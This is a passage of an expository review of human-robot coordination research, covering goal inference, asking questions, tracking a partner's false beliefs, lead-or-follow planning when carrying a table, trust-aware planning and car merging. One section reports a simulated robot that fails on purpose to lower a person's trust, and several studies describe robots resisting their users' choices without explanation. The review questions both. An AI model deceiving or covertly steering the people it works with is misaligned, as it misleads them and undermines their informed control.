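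Only three real trials followed, with members of the research group who had not worked on the project. One participant objected that the robot had started blending too early, and another that it had poured oil into the bowl. The robot also needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step, a long wait for someone cooking with it.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for a different part of the problem, predicting what the person will do. A person and a robot build one structure from nine coloured pieces, and each has a private picture of how it should look from their own side. For every picture the person might have, the model predicts which pieces they would place. It then compares these predictions with the pieces the person placed, and the robot updates its estimate of which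 picture the person has. A rule-based program rejects any move that would leave a piece hanging in the air. This method is inverse planning with a language model in place of the planning program. Whether such models can keep track of a partner's false beliefs is a separate question.

Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. All five finished with both language-model versions, taking 5.2 steps on average with the full system and 6.4 when the robot did not estimate their understanding of the task. With a policy trained by reinforcement learning, one finished and the other four gave up in frustration after eight to fourteen steps. Average trust scores rose from 68.6 beforehand to 84.9 with the full system and 81.1 without the estimate, and fell to 57.1 with the learned policy. The difference between the two language-model versions is small for a sample of five. The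 learned policy did much worse, but it did not use speech as input, whereas people could talk to the language-model robots.

The results with simulated partners were nearly the opposite. A pair of learned policies succeeded in all ten episodes, taking five steps each time. A pair of language-model planners succeeded in six of ten, and a mixed pair never succeeded. The learned policies had trained together and worked well as a pair, but this did not make them good at zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner that was absent from training. The language-model planner often failed with a copy of itself but never with a person, so the human participants were probably correcting some of its mistakes.

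### Asking, waiting or guessing

A robot that can talk could ask its partner which dish they are making. Suppose a wrong move wastes one step and asking is as bad as losing 0.3 of a step. If the robot's best guess has a 0.5 probability of being right, acting on it wastes half a step on average, so the robot should ask. At 0.9, acting wastes only 0.1 of a step on average, so the robot should act. But if both dishes still need an onion, the robot can fetch it without wasting a step and ask later.

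*Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Macke, Mirsky and Stone, 2021) makes the last point precise: a question can be worth asking only while the partner's goal is ambiguous and the robot's best action depends on the answer. In one example, a partner walks across a grid towards one of two goals and might not reveal which until the fifth step. A question might be worth asking at steps 4 and 5 if the robot's own routes diverge at step 4, but never if they diverge at step 7. Earlier work planned for the worst case, in which the partner reveals the goal as late as possible. But a partner who picks at random among the shortest routes in this example reveals it after two or three steps on average, depending on the goal. Macke and colleagues plan with the average instead, and in simulation their teams needed fewer steps in total than teams using earlier rules.

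BALI uses a cruder test, in which the robot asks a question when its uncertainty about the dish exceeds a threshold that is highest just after a question and then falls. BALI measures uncertainty as a fraction of the maximum possible for that number of dishes, so it is 1 when four dishes are equally likely and 0.68 when one has a probability of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each. The threshold stops the robot from pestering people, but the robot may still ask when the answer would not change its next move.

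Mannem and colleagues tested how a robot's questions affect a person who is busy with another task. They had 30 students walk to one of four stations while remembering ten words. In some trials, a robot asked them on the way where they were going so that it could fetch the right pen. Over 450 trials with questions, the students recalled about 75% of the words, the same as in the trials without one. However, they rated the robot as significantly less helpful when it asked, usually by less than a point out of five. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked from 5 metres away or used the open question "What station are you going to?" instead of a yes-or-no question.

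These ratings may exaggerate the drawback of asking questions. A hidden operator steered the robot and had it bring the right pen whatever the student answered, so no student saw a question prevent a mistake. The trial without questions also always came first. But the ratings could also understate the drawback, because the students walked only one metre every five seconds and had plenty of time to answer. A cook with a pan on the stove may have less patience.

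He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, studied a robot that helps the same household for several days and can ask about what it doesn't know. They score it by

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

The score counts each question as an extra step in which the robot helped with nothing. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60. One that asks at every fourth step and is right 80% of the time scores 0.64, but one that asks at every step and is right 95% of the time scores only 0.48. In simulated homes, robots that could ask beat robots that only inferred, on both accuracy and this score. The penalty for asking seems harsh, because a step in the simulation stands for an hour and the exchanges that Mannem and colleagues studied took about five seconds.

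The simulated residents in He and colleagues' study had routines and memories, but a real resident might tire of the robot's questions or start announcing the dish before it can ask. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) warns that tests with simulated people who do not adapt to the robot favour methods that do worse once real users adapt. Its own test uses a language model to simulate that adaptation, which is closer to a real household but still does not involve one.

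## Tracking what the partner knows when the two share a plan

A cook who stays in the kitchen can see what the robot has done. If the cook leaves to answer the door, the robot may finish several steps or change the plan, and the cook may come back with a false belief about the state of the meal. To help then, the robot must estimate what the cook knows as well as what the cook wants.

### Sensible actions that look like mistakes

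Psychologists study this ability with the Sally–Anne test. Sally puts a ball in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the ball to a box. The experimenter then asks a child who has watched all this where Sally will look for the ball. Children who understand false beliefs name the basket, while others tend to name the box because they know the ball is there.

A false belief also changes what counts as help. *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which infants watched a toy move from one box to another. An adult then struggled to open the first box, and the infant could help. An adult who saw the toy move presumably wants the first box open, but one who missed the move wants the toy, so the infant should open the second box.

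Goal inference goes wrong in such cases because it looks for the goal that would make an action efficient given the facts, whereas people act on what they believe. Suppose Ana keeps salt in the left cupboard and sugar in the right one, and the robot swaps them while she is out. When she returns, she walks to the left cupboard. Before she moved, the robot had used the recipe to assign a probability of 0.8 to her wanting salt and 0.2 to her wanting sugar. It also assumes a 90% chance that a person will go to the cupboard where they think the item they want is.

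If the robot assumes that Ana knows the facts, it computes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for salt and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for sugar, so the probability of sugar rises to 0.69. If it assumes that she believes the jars are where she left them, it computes 0.72 for salt and 0.02 for sugar, and the probability of salt rises to 0.97. A robot that is unsure what she knows can infer her goal and her belief together:

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal) × P(belief)

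*Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, by Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, describes a robot that tries to explain a teammate's unexpected actions. It simulates several versions of the teammate, including some with different knowledge and beliefs, and picks the most likely explanation.

### A separate record for each partner

By 2014, robots had passed versions of the Sally–Anne test, but passing it does not enable a robot to decide when to speak. *Decisional issues during Human-Robot Joint Action* (Devin, 2017) describes a system for making that decision, which Devin and Rachid Alami first presented in 2016. The robot keeps its own record of the goal, the shared plan and the state of the world. For each person, it also records the goal they are pursuing, the goal they think the robot is pursuing, and what they believe about the plan and the state of the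 world. Both the robot's version of the plan and the person's list each action as done, in progress, possible now, or planned for later.

The robot updates its record of what a person knows according to what that person could have noticed. For visible facts, such as where a book is, software works out what the person can see from where they stand. They learn a hidden fact, such as whether an opaque bottle is full, only by doing or watching the action that caused it, or by hearing about it. They know an action is in progress if they can see whoever is doing it. They can work out that an action is finished if they knew it was under way or due and can now see its effects.

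The robot then compares the records and speaks only about differences that could affect the task. If the person could take their next step but doesn't know it, the robot first looks for a finished action they missed and tells them about it, then adds any other fact they still need. If they are likely to act too early because they wrongly think an earlier step has succeeded, it corrects them. It also announces its own next action if they have no reason to expect it, and tells them when the team has reached the goal or has to give it up.

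In one of Devin's scenarios, the robot and a person, here called Ana, have to take three books off a table, sweep it and put the books back. Ana moves the blue book to her shelf and leaves while the robot is moving the grey one. She was supposed to move the white book too, but she stays away, so the robot makes a new plan, moves the white book itself and sweeps the table. Suppose it also rinses its cloth, which is not in Devin's version.

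| Action | Robot's own record | Its estimate of Ana's record while she is away | Its estimate once she is back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves the grey book | Done | In progress | Done |
| Ana moves the blue book | Done | Done | Done |
| Robot moves the white book | Done | Possible now | Done |
| Robot sweeps the table | Done | For later | Possible now |
| Robot rinses its cloth | Done | For later | For later |
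| Ana puts the blue book back | Possible now | For later | For later |

When Ana returns, she can see the grey and white books on the robot's shelf, so the robot doesn't mention them. Devin assumes that nobody can tell by looking whether the table has been swept, and the same goes for the cloth. Ana can't put her book back until the table is clean, so the robot tells her that it has swept. Nothing she has to do depends on the cloth, so the robot can leave that difference uncorrected. Telling her about the sweeping also corrects the last row, because Ana can now work out that it is her turn.

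The system assumes that the person always has the robot's current plan and can be wrong only about how much of it has been done. In the example, Ana left before the plan changed, but the robot assumes she knows the new one. The mistake does no harm here because she can see where the white book went. Had the new plan given her a different job, the robot might have waited for her to start it. If a person who should know what to do does nothing, the robot in Devin's system asks them to do it. If they still don't, it makes another plan without that action.

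### Fewer remarks, but not clearly better ones

Devin compared the system with two that gave more information, using 100 simulated runs in which the person left and returned at random times. In the second task, an inventory, the partners scanned coloured objects and sorted them into boxes. The table shows the average number of pieces of information the robot gave.

| What the robot reported | Clean the table | Inventory |
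|---|---|---|
| Only what the person needed | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Every action the person had missed | 2.14 | 2.61 |
| Every action of its own | 3.72 | 10.0 |

The robot talks less according to these figures, but they don't show whether people work better with it, because the simulated person only carried out the plan.

In a later study, 21 people worked with a real robot on a version of the inventory, with some of the objects in another room. During a trial run, some participants had hurried back or stayed in front of the robot to avoid missing anything. In the study itself, Devin therefore sent everyone away partway through to build something out of Lego.

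Each participant tried four versions of the robot: two older ones, which said either almost nothing or almost everything, and two new ones, which tracked the person's knowledge. The new versions scored significantly higher overall (p = .001), but not for how they spoke (p = .31). They also left some decisions about who would do what until the last moment, which may explain much of their advantage, since it was clearest in the ratings of the robot's actions. Some participants said constant talk was comforting because they felt stressed, but would annoy them if they worked with the robot often. Ratings from a single session may therefore understate the value of a robot that speaks selectively.

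### Planning for an absence

Devin's robot corrects a false belief once it has arisen. But some absences are predictable because the task sends the person out of the room. *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) gives the example of cooking pasta. The robot turns on the stove, the person fetches the pasta from the next room and pours it in, and either of them can salt the water. The robot also has to clean the counter, which isn't part of the shared task. Anyone who comes in can see that the stove is on, but not whether the water has been salted.

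When a robot and a person cook pasta together, the person may salt the water first or fetch the pasta first. The planner prepares for both, and simulates what the person would observe in each possible course of events. If the robot salts the water while the person is in the next room, the person comes back unsure whether it has been salted and may add more. The planner can prevent this by having the robot briefly tell the person, or by delaying the salting until the person is there to watch. It takes no such step for the stove, because the person will see it, or for the counter, because it doesn't affect their part of the task.

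Postponing wastes little time here because the robot can clean the counter in the meantime. If salting were the only job left, telling the person would be quicker. The planner needs a prewritten model of the person's possible actions and assumes that only one partner acts at a time. It also can't foresee a phone call, so a robot would still need something like Devin's method for unexpected absences.

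### Two toys in the fog

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested what people think of a robot that corrects their false beliefs. In an online study, 110 participants each worked with a simulated robot that had to tidy away a ball and a teddy bear. Participants saw where the toys were before fog hid the room and the program swapped the toys. The robot then asked which side it should start with. Each participant saw one of four versions.

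| What the robot took into account | What it did |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and wishes | Went to the chosen side, reported the swap and asked which toy to take |
| Beliefs only | Reported the swap and took the toy it had found |
| Wishes only | Went to the chosen side and said it was taking the object the person had suggested |
| Neither | Went to the other side and said it was taking the object |

The researchers measured transparency by asking participants how well they understood the robot, how well they could predict it, and whether it behaved as they expected. The two versions that reported the swap scored significantly higher than the two that didn't. Whether the robot also asked about the person's wishes made no significant difference. The researchers had also predicted that people would trust the most transparent robot most, but the only significant difference in trust was between the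 "beliefs only" version and the one that considered neither beliefs nor wishes.

The result shows that people like to hear about a change they have missed. It is weaker evidence for the value of tracking beliefs, because every participant had missed the swap, so a robot that announced every change to everyone would have done just as well. To show this value, the study would have needed some participants who already knew about the swap, and a robot that said nothing about it to them.

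Devin's robot assumes that anyone who hears a remark accepts it, but this robot's model can infer whether the person believed the correction. Suppose someone asks for the ball and the robot reports that it has found the teddy bear instead. If they then send the robot to the other side, the model infers that they now know about the swap. If they tell the robot to pick up the toy in front of it, the model infers that they still expect a ball, until they see the teddy bear in its grip. This second inference may be wrong, since both toys have to be put away and the person may not mind which goes first.

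Tailoring explanations to the listener can backfire. *Using Theory of Mind in Explanations for Fostering Transparency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), by some of the same researchers, reports a study with 143 participants. Explanations made the robot more transparent, but ratings were lower when the explanations took account of what people already knew. This fits the comments of Devin's participants who liked constant talk. *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots* (2025) adds that an accurate correction may fail if people find it intrusive or unreliable.

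There is some evidence that timely information from the robot improves the work. In a sushi-making task by Buehler and colleagues, reviewed by Angelopoulos and colleagues, people who got this help noticed what they had missed much sooner than people who got none. However, a hidden operator controlled the robot, so the result shows what good tracking could achieve but doesn't show that a program has achieved it.

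### What the person thinks the robot knows

People can also be wrong about the robot. Devin's record includes the goal they think the robot is pursuing and the action they expect from it next. The robot assumes that anyone who can see it knows its goal, which is a crude rule. In the tea experiment, people watched the arm closely, but some still thought it was searching for a cup. Lemaignan, Warnier and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that reasons explicitly about whether the person is watching it, which matters because an action can inform only someone who sees it.

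Devin's system leaves out what the person thinks the robot has seen. Suppose Ana salts the water while the robot's camera points at the counter. She assumes it saw her and says nothing, and the robot adds salt again. The water is unsalted in both the robot's own record and its record of Ana's beliefs, so it finds no difference to discuss. It would need a third record, of what Ana thinks it knows, to recognise that she might have stayed silent because she thought it had seen her. Devin cites research suggesting that going beyond this level of "she thinks that I know" doesn't help in cooperative tasks.

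People judge what a robot knows partly from how it behaves. Angelopoulos and colleagues asked participants how aware the robot was of what they knew about the map. The version that considered both beliefs and wishes scored significantly higher than the one that considered neither (p = .007), but no other difference was significant.

### Language models as record keepers

Someone has to tell Devin's system what each action changes and whether a person could see the result. A language model could supply much of this from general knowledge, such as the fact that salt dissolves in water. It is harder to distinguish, throughout a long task, what has happened from what an absent person knows. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper, *Theory of Mind Abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction: An Illusion?*,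 which found that language models did not represent mental states reliably. That finding may not hold for current models.

A perfect score on the Sally–Anne test would not prove that one of today's models has theory of mind, because the story is so well known that the model may recognise it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, report on a January 2026 workshop where participants looked for problems that require theory of mind and go beyond that test. The psychologist Geoff Bird called on researchers to abandon inadequate benchmarks, and the computer scientist Maarten Sap pointed to critical gaps in how current models make inferences about individuals and relationships.

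A test for robots would need the person to be away several times, and it would need to include facts that the person saw, heard about or could work out. It would have to count both unnecessary remarks and failures to notice the person's false beliefs as errors. Otherwise a model could get full marks by assuming that the person never knows anything, and a robot using it would talk as much as the robot that reported its every action.

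A designer can also keep the record outside the language model. In the same volume, Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, a program that helps students on an online master's course meet one another and has served over 11,000 users in ten semesters. It extracts facts from students' introductions and stores them in a database. If a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as their home. When the student objects, a second layer of the program finds the step that went wrong, changes the entry and explains the correction. SAMI stores facts about people, not their false beliefs, but a robot could use the same arrangement to track what its partner believes. If the robot wrongly recorded that Ana had seen it sweep the table, she could tell it, and it could find and correct that entry.

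## Leading or following when a person and a robot carry a table

A person and a robot carrying a table can share a goal, know exactly how far they have got, and still try to turn it in opposite directions. Suppose Ana and a robot must turn a table to get it out through a door. If they turn it clockwise, the robot will face the door and its forward-facing sensor can detect the exit. If they turn it anticlockwise, the robot will face back into the room and be more likely to hit something on the way out. Ana doesn't know about the sensor, and she starts turning the table anticlockwise because it already points slightly that way. The robot can follow her, or it can keep turning clockwise and see whether she gives way.

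*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a planner for deciding whether the robot should lead or follow. Unlike most of the joystick systems described earlier, it doesn't assume that the user has chosen the right goal or will keep to it.

### A partner who might switch

The planner represents Ana with the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model. At any moment she follows a mode, which is one complete way of doing the task, such as turning the table anticlockwise until it fits. She also infers the robot's mode from its last k moves. The model leaves out earlier moves because people in the middle of a fast task have little time to reflect. If the two modes differ, she switches to the robot's mode with probability α and otherwise keeps her own. Her adaptability, α, ranges from 0, where she never switches, to 1, where she switches immediately.

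The length of the robot's memory, k, affected whether it could tell that a person was refusing to adapt. In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers set k to 1, and in 23% of cases both partners gave way at once, each switching to the other's direction. When the person then went back to their original direction, the robot compared this only with its own previous move, which had been in that same direction. It wrongly concluded that the person was adapting to it and kept opposing them. With k = 3, the robot recognised the refusal.

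Suppose the better way is worth 10, Ana's way is worth 6, and one disagreement costs 1 because the table stands still. If the robot yields immediately, the team gets 6. If it insists once, and yields if she refuses, the team can expect

10α + 6(1 − α) − 1 = 5 + 4α

This exceeds 6 when α is above 0.25. The robot isn't given α, so it assigns equal starting probabilities to five possible values. When Ana refuses, the robot uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of each value by 1 − α.

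| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After one refusal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After two refusals | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |

At the start, insisting once is worth 7 on average, so the robot insists. After one refusal, the average α is 0.25, and another attempt is worth no more than yielding. After two refusals, another attempt is worth only about 5.7, so the robot turns the table Ana's way. If she had switched after the first clash, the average α would have risen to 0.75 and the robot would have kept to the better way.

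The real planner looks further ahead. It solves a POMDP in which only α is hidden, with 734 combinations of table angle and recent modes for each of the five values of α. It has no explicit penalty for disagreement, but later rewards count for less, so the robot still loses reward when the table stands still. The robot can also insist partly to learn α. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that in a longer task the robot might oppose someone who is doing the right thing, at a stage where delay matters little, to find out how they will react at a stage where it matters a lot.

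### Who changed their way of turning the table

In an online study, 69 people clicked buttons to turn a simulated table with HERB, the robot from the cup videos. The researchers told them that the table started out turned slightly anticlockwise, which made the worse direction look shorter. They kept only the data from people who preferred that direction. If the person and the robot chose opposite directions, the table didn't move and the person saw a message with the reason. Each person worked with one of three versions of the robot.

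| Robot | What it did | People who ended with the better way |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always turned the table clockwise | All, because the table would move no other way |
| Mutual adaptation | Insisted until it judged the person unlikely to switch | 57% |
| Cross-training | Learned the person's preference by swapping roles | 26% |

The difference between 57% and 26% was significant (p = .036). The cross-training robot had also begun by turning the table clockwise, so its partners had seen the better way too. People rated HERB as more trustworthy when it adapted than when it was fixed (p = .048), but they were not significantly more satisfied with the team. Trust in the adapting robot was no worse than trust in the cross-training one, within a margin of half a point out of five. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues) quotes comments from the same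 study. People who gave way tended to make excuses for the robot, for instance that it might be unable to move backwards. Some who didn't want to give way to the fixed robot called it "stubborn".

The researchers expected people who had refused to switch to do so later, once they trusted the robot more. They reset the robot's estimate of α and had 43 people do the task again. Those who had refused trusted the robot more by then, but only 13% of them switched. Overall, 47% took the better way in the first part and 53% in the second, which is not a significant difference.

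Something similar happened when people moved on to a different task. In a simulated hallway, where the robot always aimed for the side the person had chosen, 48% of 65 people gave way. Another 58 people did the table task and then the hallway. Of those who had refused to adapt to the robot with the table, 79% refused again, while those who had adapted split evenly. Several of the refusers explained that HERB had given in before and they expected it to do so again. The model treats α as fixed during a task, but these people were also estimating the robot's adaptability, and they had learned from its yielding to hold out. If a household robot always gives in after two refusals, hardly anyone may adapt to it after the first week.

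### Swapping roles

The cross-training robot comes from an earlier study, *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, by Nikolaidis and Shah (2013). They borrowed the idea from human teams, whose members sometimes swap jobs to learn what their colleagues need from them. In the study, a person places three screws and a robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws first, and others want each one drilled before they place the next.

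Training takes place in a virtual workshop and alternates between two phases. In the forward phase, each partner does their own job, and the robot updates its probabilities for what the person will do next. In the rotation phase, the person drills and the robot places screws. Each time the person drills, the program adds a fixed amount to the reward for that action in that situation, so the robot learns how the person would like it to drill. The robot then computes a new plan from the updated probabilities and rewards.

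Nikolaidis and Shah compared cross-training with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the person rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. All 36 participants then did the task with a real industrial robot. People who had cross-trained rated its trustworthiness at 4.05 out of 5, compared with 3.00 in the other group. The researchers measured fluency in the 20 people who wanted to place one screw while the robot drilled another. Person and robot moved at the same time for 5.4 seconds after cross-training, compared with 3.2 seconds after rating, an increase of 71%. People stood idle for 7.2 seconds instead of 10.2, a decrease of 29%. The paper reports a 41% decrease, but 41% is how much larger 10.2 is than 7.2.

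Shah told New Atlas she thought the improvement came from the person, because swapping roles teaches people what the robot can do and is likely to do. But the algorithm doesn't consider whether a preference is good. That hardly matters with screws, where any order will do, but a robot that learns Ana's preference perfectly will carry the table through the door facing the wrong way.

### Adding a joystick and a voice

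If Ana and the robot push a table in opposite directions, it doesn't move. In shared autonomy, only the robot moves the arm, so it could ignore the joystick and go to the goal it rates higher. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) therefore added a penalty for disagreeing with the user. The better goal had a reward of 11 and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement reduced the reward by 0.32. By the same arithmetic as before, insisting for one step is worthwhile if α is above 0.32. The robot also had to estimate the user's goal along with α.

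In a test with a real robot arm, 51 people had to clear two bottles off a table three times. With the adapting robot, 9 of 16 people (56%) steered to the robot's preferred bottle in the final trial, and 12 did so at least once. With a robot that always helped them towards their own goal, only 2 of 17 ever changed goal. People trusted the adapting robot significantly more than one that ignored their wishes (p = .010), and not significantly less than the one that always complied. The results agree well with the online study's, but participants had heard beforehand that the robot had "a mind of its own", which may have made its resistance easier to accept.

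A robot can also persuade its partner by talking. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) tested this with 151 people and the same simulated table in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their planner adds a hidden variable, compliance, which is the probability that a person follows a spoken command. It is separate from α because people may obey a request but resist a push. Without speech, 60% of people switched to the better way of turning the table. When the robot could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone did. People trusted the talking robot about as much as the silent one.

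When the robot could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" instead, 79% of people changed, which was not significantly more than with the silent robot, and the researchers could not show that trust had held up. Some people doubted the claim, and one suggested that the robot might have been programmed to oppose them. In a follow-up without "I think", the share rose to 90%, but this was also not a significant improvement, and people still had doubts. Neither sentence gave people a reason they could check. The researchers cite a driving study in which people preferred messages that gave a reason, such as an obstacle ahead, and drove better with them. They did not test a similar message from HERB, such as that it can see the exit only when it faces the door.

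### Planning over the person's trust

In all these studies, trust was an outcome that people were asked about afterwards. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, made trust the hidden variable in the robot's plan. Their robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As it reaches for each object, the person can let it continue or take the object themselves.

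The team scores 0 if the person steps in, gains 3 if the robot moves the glass successfully, and loses 9 if the robot breaks it. Someone who thinks the robot will succeed with probability b expects 3b − 9(1 − b) from letting it try, which is negative when b is below 0.75. In the noisily rational model that Chen and colleagues use, a person with b = 0.6 lets the robot take the glass with probability 0.14, and a person with b = 0.9 does so with probability 0.86. With a bottle, the team gains 1 if the robot succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so the person with b = 0.6 lets the robot continue with probability 0.65.

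A person's trust in the robot, on a scale from 1 to 7, determines b. In data from 222 people online, trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and it fell further when it had been high. A robot that plans with this model starts with the bottles, where people rarely stop it, and leaves the glass until they trust it more. A robot that ignores trust starts with the glass, the most valuable object.

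In an online test with 201 people, those with the trust-aware robot stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. With a real robot and 20 people, the reductions were 71% and 100%. Teams with the trust-aware robot also scored significantly higher in both tests. The comparison doesn't show that the robot needs to estimate trust, since a robot with a fixed rule to start with the cheap objects might have done as well. The trust model also didn't predict people's decisions much better than a model without trust. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) still treats trust as a hidden variable and uses it to predict when a person will take over.

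The robot never failed in these tests, so people were always right to trust it more. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten, and allowed it to fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to see whether the person would step in. If they didn't, it inferred that they trusted it too much, and deliberately failed with the bottles so that they would stop it when it reached for the glass. This strategy scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to make people trust it as much as possible.

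### Learning to carry from pairs of people

All these planners need someone to list the possible ways of doing the task and assign each a value. More recent systems for carrying objects learn from recordings of people instead. Ng and colleagues trained a model to predict how a carried object would move next. *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2026) takes the same approach over longer periods with a system called PROACT, which learned from 31 pairs of people who carried a 27 kg stretcher-like object around obstacles.

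PROACT has no modes and no α. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, receives the object's recent motion and a route from an ordinary path planner. It predicts how a human pair would move and turn the object along that route, and the robot adopts the first step of the prediction as its own intended motion. A second component measures the force at the robot's hand and adds a velocity in the direction of the person's push:

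robot's velocity = predicted velocity + response to the person's force

Suppose the network predicts a forward velocity of 0.4 metres per second, and every 10 newtons of force from the person changes that velocity by 0.1 metres per second. If the person holds the object back with 20 newtons, the robot slows to 0.2 metres per second, and at 40 newtons it stops. The robot leads by default, but the person can overrule it at any moment by pulling hard enough.

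Six members of the research group, none of whom had used the system before, carried a storage box with a real robot through a course with several turns, in 108 trials. PROACT reduced interaction work, a measure of physical effort, by 59% and the time taken by 13% compared with a robot that only responded to force. Compared with a hand-designed motion planner, it reduced them by 20% and 7%. So most of the reduction in effort came from the robot having any plan of its own, and a smaller part came from learning how people carry things. The box weighed under 4 kg, and six colleagues are a narrow sample.

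PROACT also does not address the original question, because the path planner has already chosen the route and both partners know the destination. If Ana wanted to turn the table the other way, the robot would sense a force but would not represent her as having a different plan or estimate whether she might give up that plan. A model trained on human pairs may also learn the wrong behavior at the door, because two people can both see the exit and have no reason to care which of them faces it.

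Researchers are collecting more varied recordings and moving to humanoid robots. *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) studies a humanoid carrying objects with a person. *CoCarry* (2026) contains 220 recordings of two people carrying objects, including on ramps and stairs, for use as reference motions for pairs of humanoids. In *CoHuB* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for humanoids, two robots carry a table through a doorway while a third holds the door. One carrier leads, walking backwards, and the other follows. The instructions assign these roles, so the robots don't have to negotiate them.

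### May a robot steer its partner?

The argument for insisting is that Ana would probably turn the table clockwise herself if she knew about the sensor. A robot that always complies mistakes her lack of information for a preference. If a user controlled such a robot with a joystick, it would help them into an unstable grasp and let the bottle fall. The robot that insists also applies only mild pressure, since it gives way after a refusal or two, and people trusted it more than a robot that never gave way.

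Ana could object that nobody asked her. The silent robot makes her choice fail until she changes it, without telling her about the sensor. This pressure affects some people more than others. Among the 43 people who repeated the table task, those who gave way at first had started out with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves. Nobody in that study knew about the sensor, so the confident people were harder to move but no better informed. This weakens a possible defence of the robot, that unsure people are right to defer to a better-informed partner.

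The robot could answer much of this objection by giving its reason, because Ana could then weigh the sensor reading against whatever made her turn the other way. A command without a reason would not let her do this, even though it persuaded everyone in the speech study. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* sets a reasonable minimum for a worker and robot handling the same object: the worker should understand when assistance is active, what the robot is controlling and how to take back control. A robot that resists without explanation does not meet this minimum, even if it is about to yield.

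The robot may also be wrong about which way is better. A designer chose its values of 10 and 6 and may have left something out. One participant complained that the fixed robot prevented the turn that would have taken them the least effort, and the robot's reward did not include that effort. In the joystick and hallway studies, the researchers defined the better goal as one that conflicted with the participant's choice. Those studies show that a robot can move people away from a preference, but not that the people were better off.

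A robot can allow for this by treating its own ranking as uncertain. Suppose it gives itself an 80% chance of being right, and the two values are reversed if it is wrong. Its own way is then worth 9.2 on average and Ana's 6.8, so insisting once is worthwhile only if α is above 0.42, instead of 0.25. At 60%, the two averages differ by only 0.8, which is less than the penalty for one disagreement, so the robot should never insist. Ana's refusal should also make the robot less sure of its ranking. The adaptation model treats every refusal as a sign of low adaptability, but Ana may have refused because she saw a toddler on the clockwise side of the table. In an assistance game, the robot instead treats a person's actions as evidence of what is worth doing.

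Failing on purpose is harder to defend because it gives the person a false belief about the bottles, which the robot can carry well. In the simulation, it does make a broken glass less likely, and it corrects the person's real mistake of trusting the robot with glasses, which it usually drops. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect a robot to deceive them, but a robot that regularly failed on purpose would make that assumption false. A robot that could speak, unlike their arm, could just warn people that it tends to drop glasses.

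## Influencing a human driver when an autonomous car merges

A person and a robot carrying a table both want to get it through the door. But when an autonomous car has to change lanes, the car and the driver in the next lane each do better by going first, and they have a few seconds to settle who does without speaking. The car can wait for a gap or try to make one. Making one changes the driver's behavior for the car's benefit, so the objections to a robot influencing its partner are stronger here than when they carry a table together.

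### Why a cautious car waits too long

Planners for autonomous cars have traditionally treated other vehicles as moving obstacles, predicting where each one will go and staying out of its way. Suppose the car needs a 30-metre gap to merge from a ramp, but the cars on the highway are 20 metres apart and all moving at the same speed. A planner that expects every driver to hold that speed finds no usable gap, so the car slows down and waits for the traffic to thin out. A human driver would edge over, and another driver would drop back to make room. The robots that froze in crowds had the same problem.

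Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, call this kind of driving defensive and opaque. They built a planner that accounts for the other driver's reaction. Their poster illustrates the difference with a lane change. A car that treats the other driver as an obstacle merges behind her, while one that expects her to brake merges ahead.

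### A driver who only reacts

Suppose Ana is driving in the lane that the car is trying to enter. The first number in each cell is the car's outcome, and the second is Ana's.

| | Ana yields | Ana keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges ahead | 1, 0 | −50, −50 |
| Car waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

There are two equilibria in which neither side chooses at random. Either the car merges and Ana yields, or the car waits and Ana keeps going. In the hallway, Ana and Ben did not mind which side they passed on, but here the car does better in the first equilibrium and Ana does better in the second. Whoever commits first gets the one they prefer. If the car is already moving over, Ana's best response is to yield, and if she has already closed the gap, the car's best response is to wait. When one player commits first and the other responds, game theorists call it a leader-follower or Stackelberg game.

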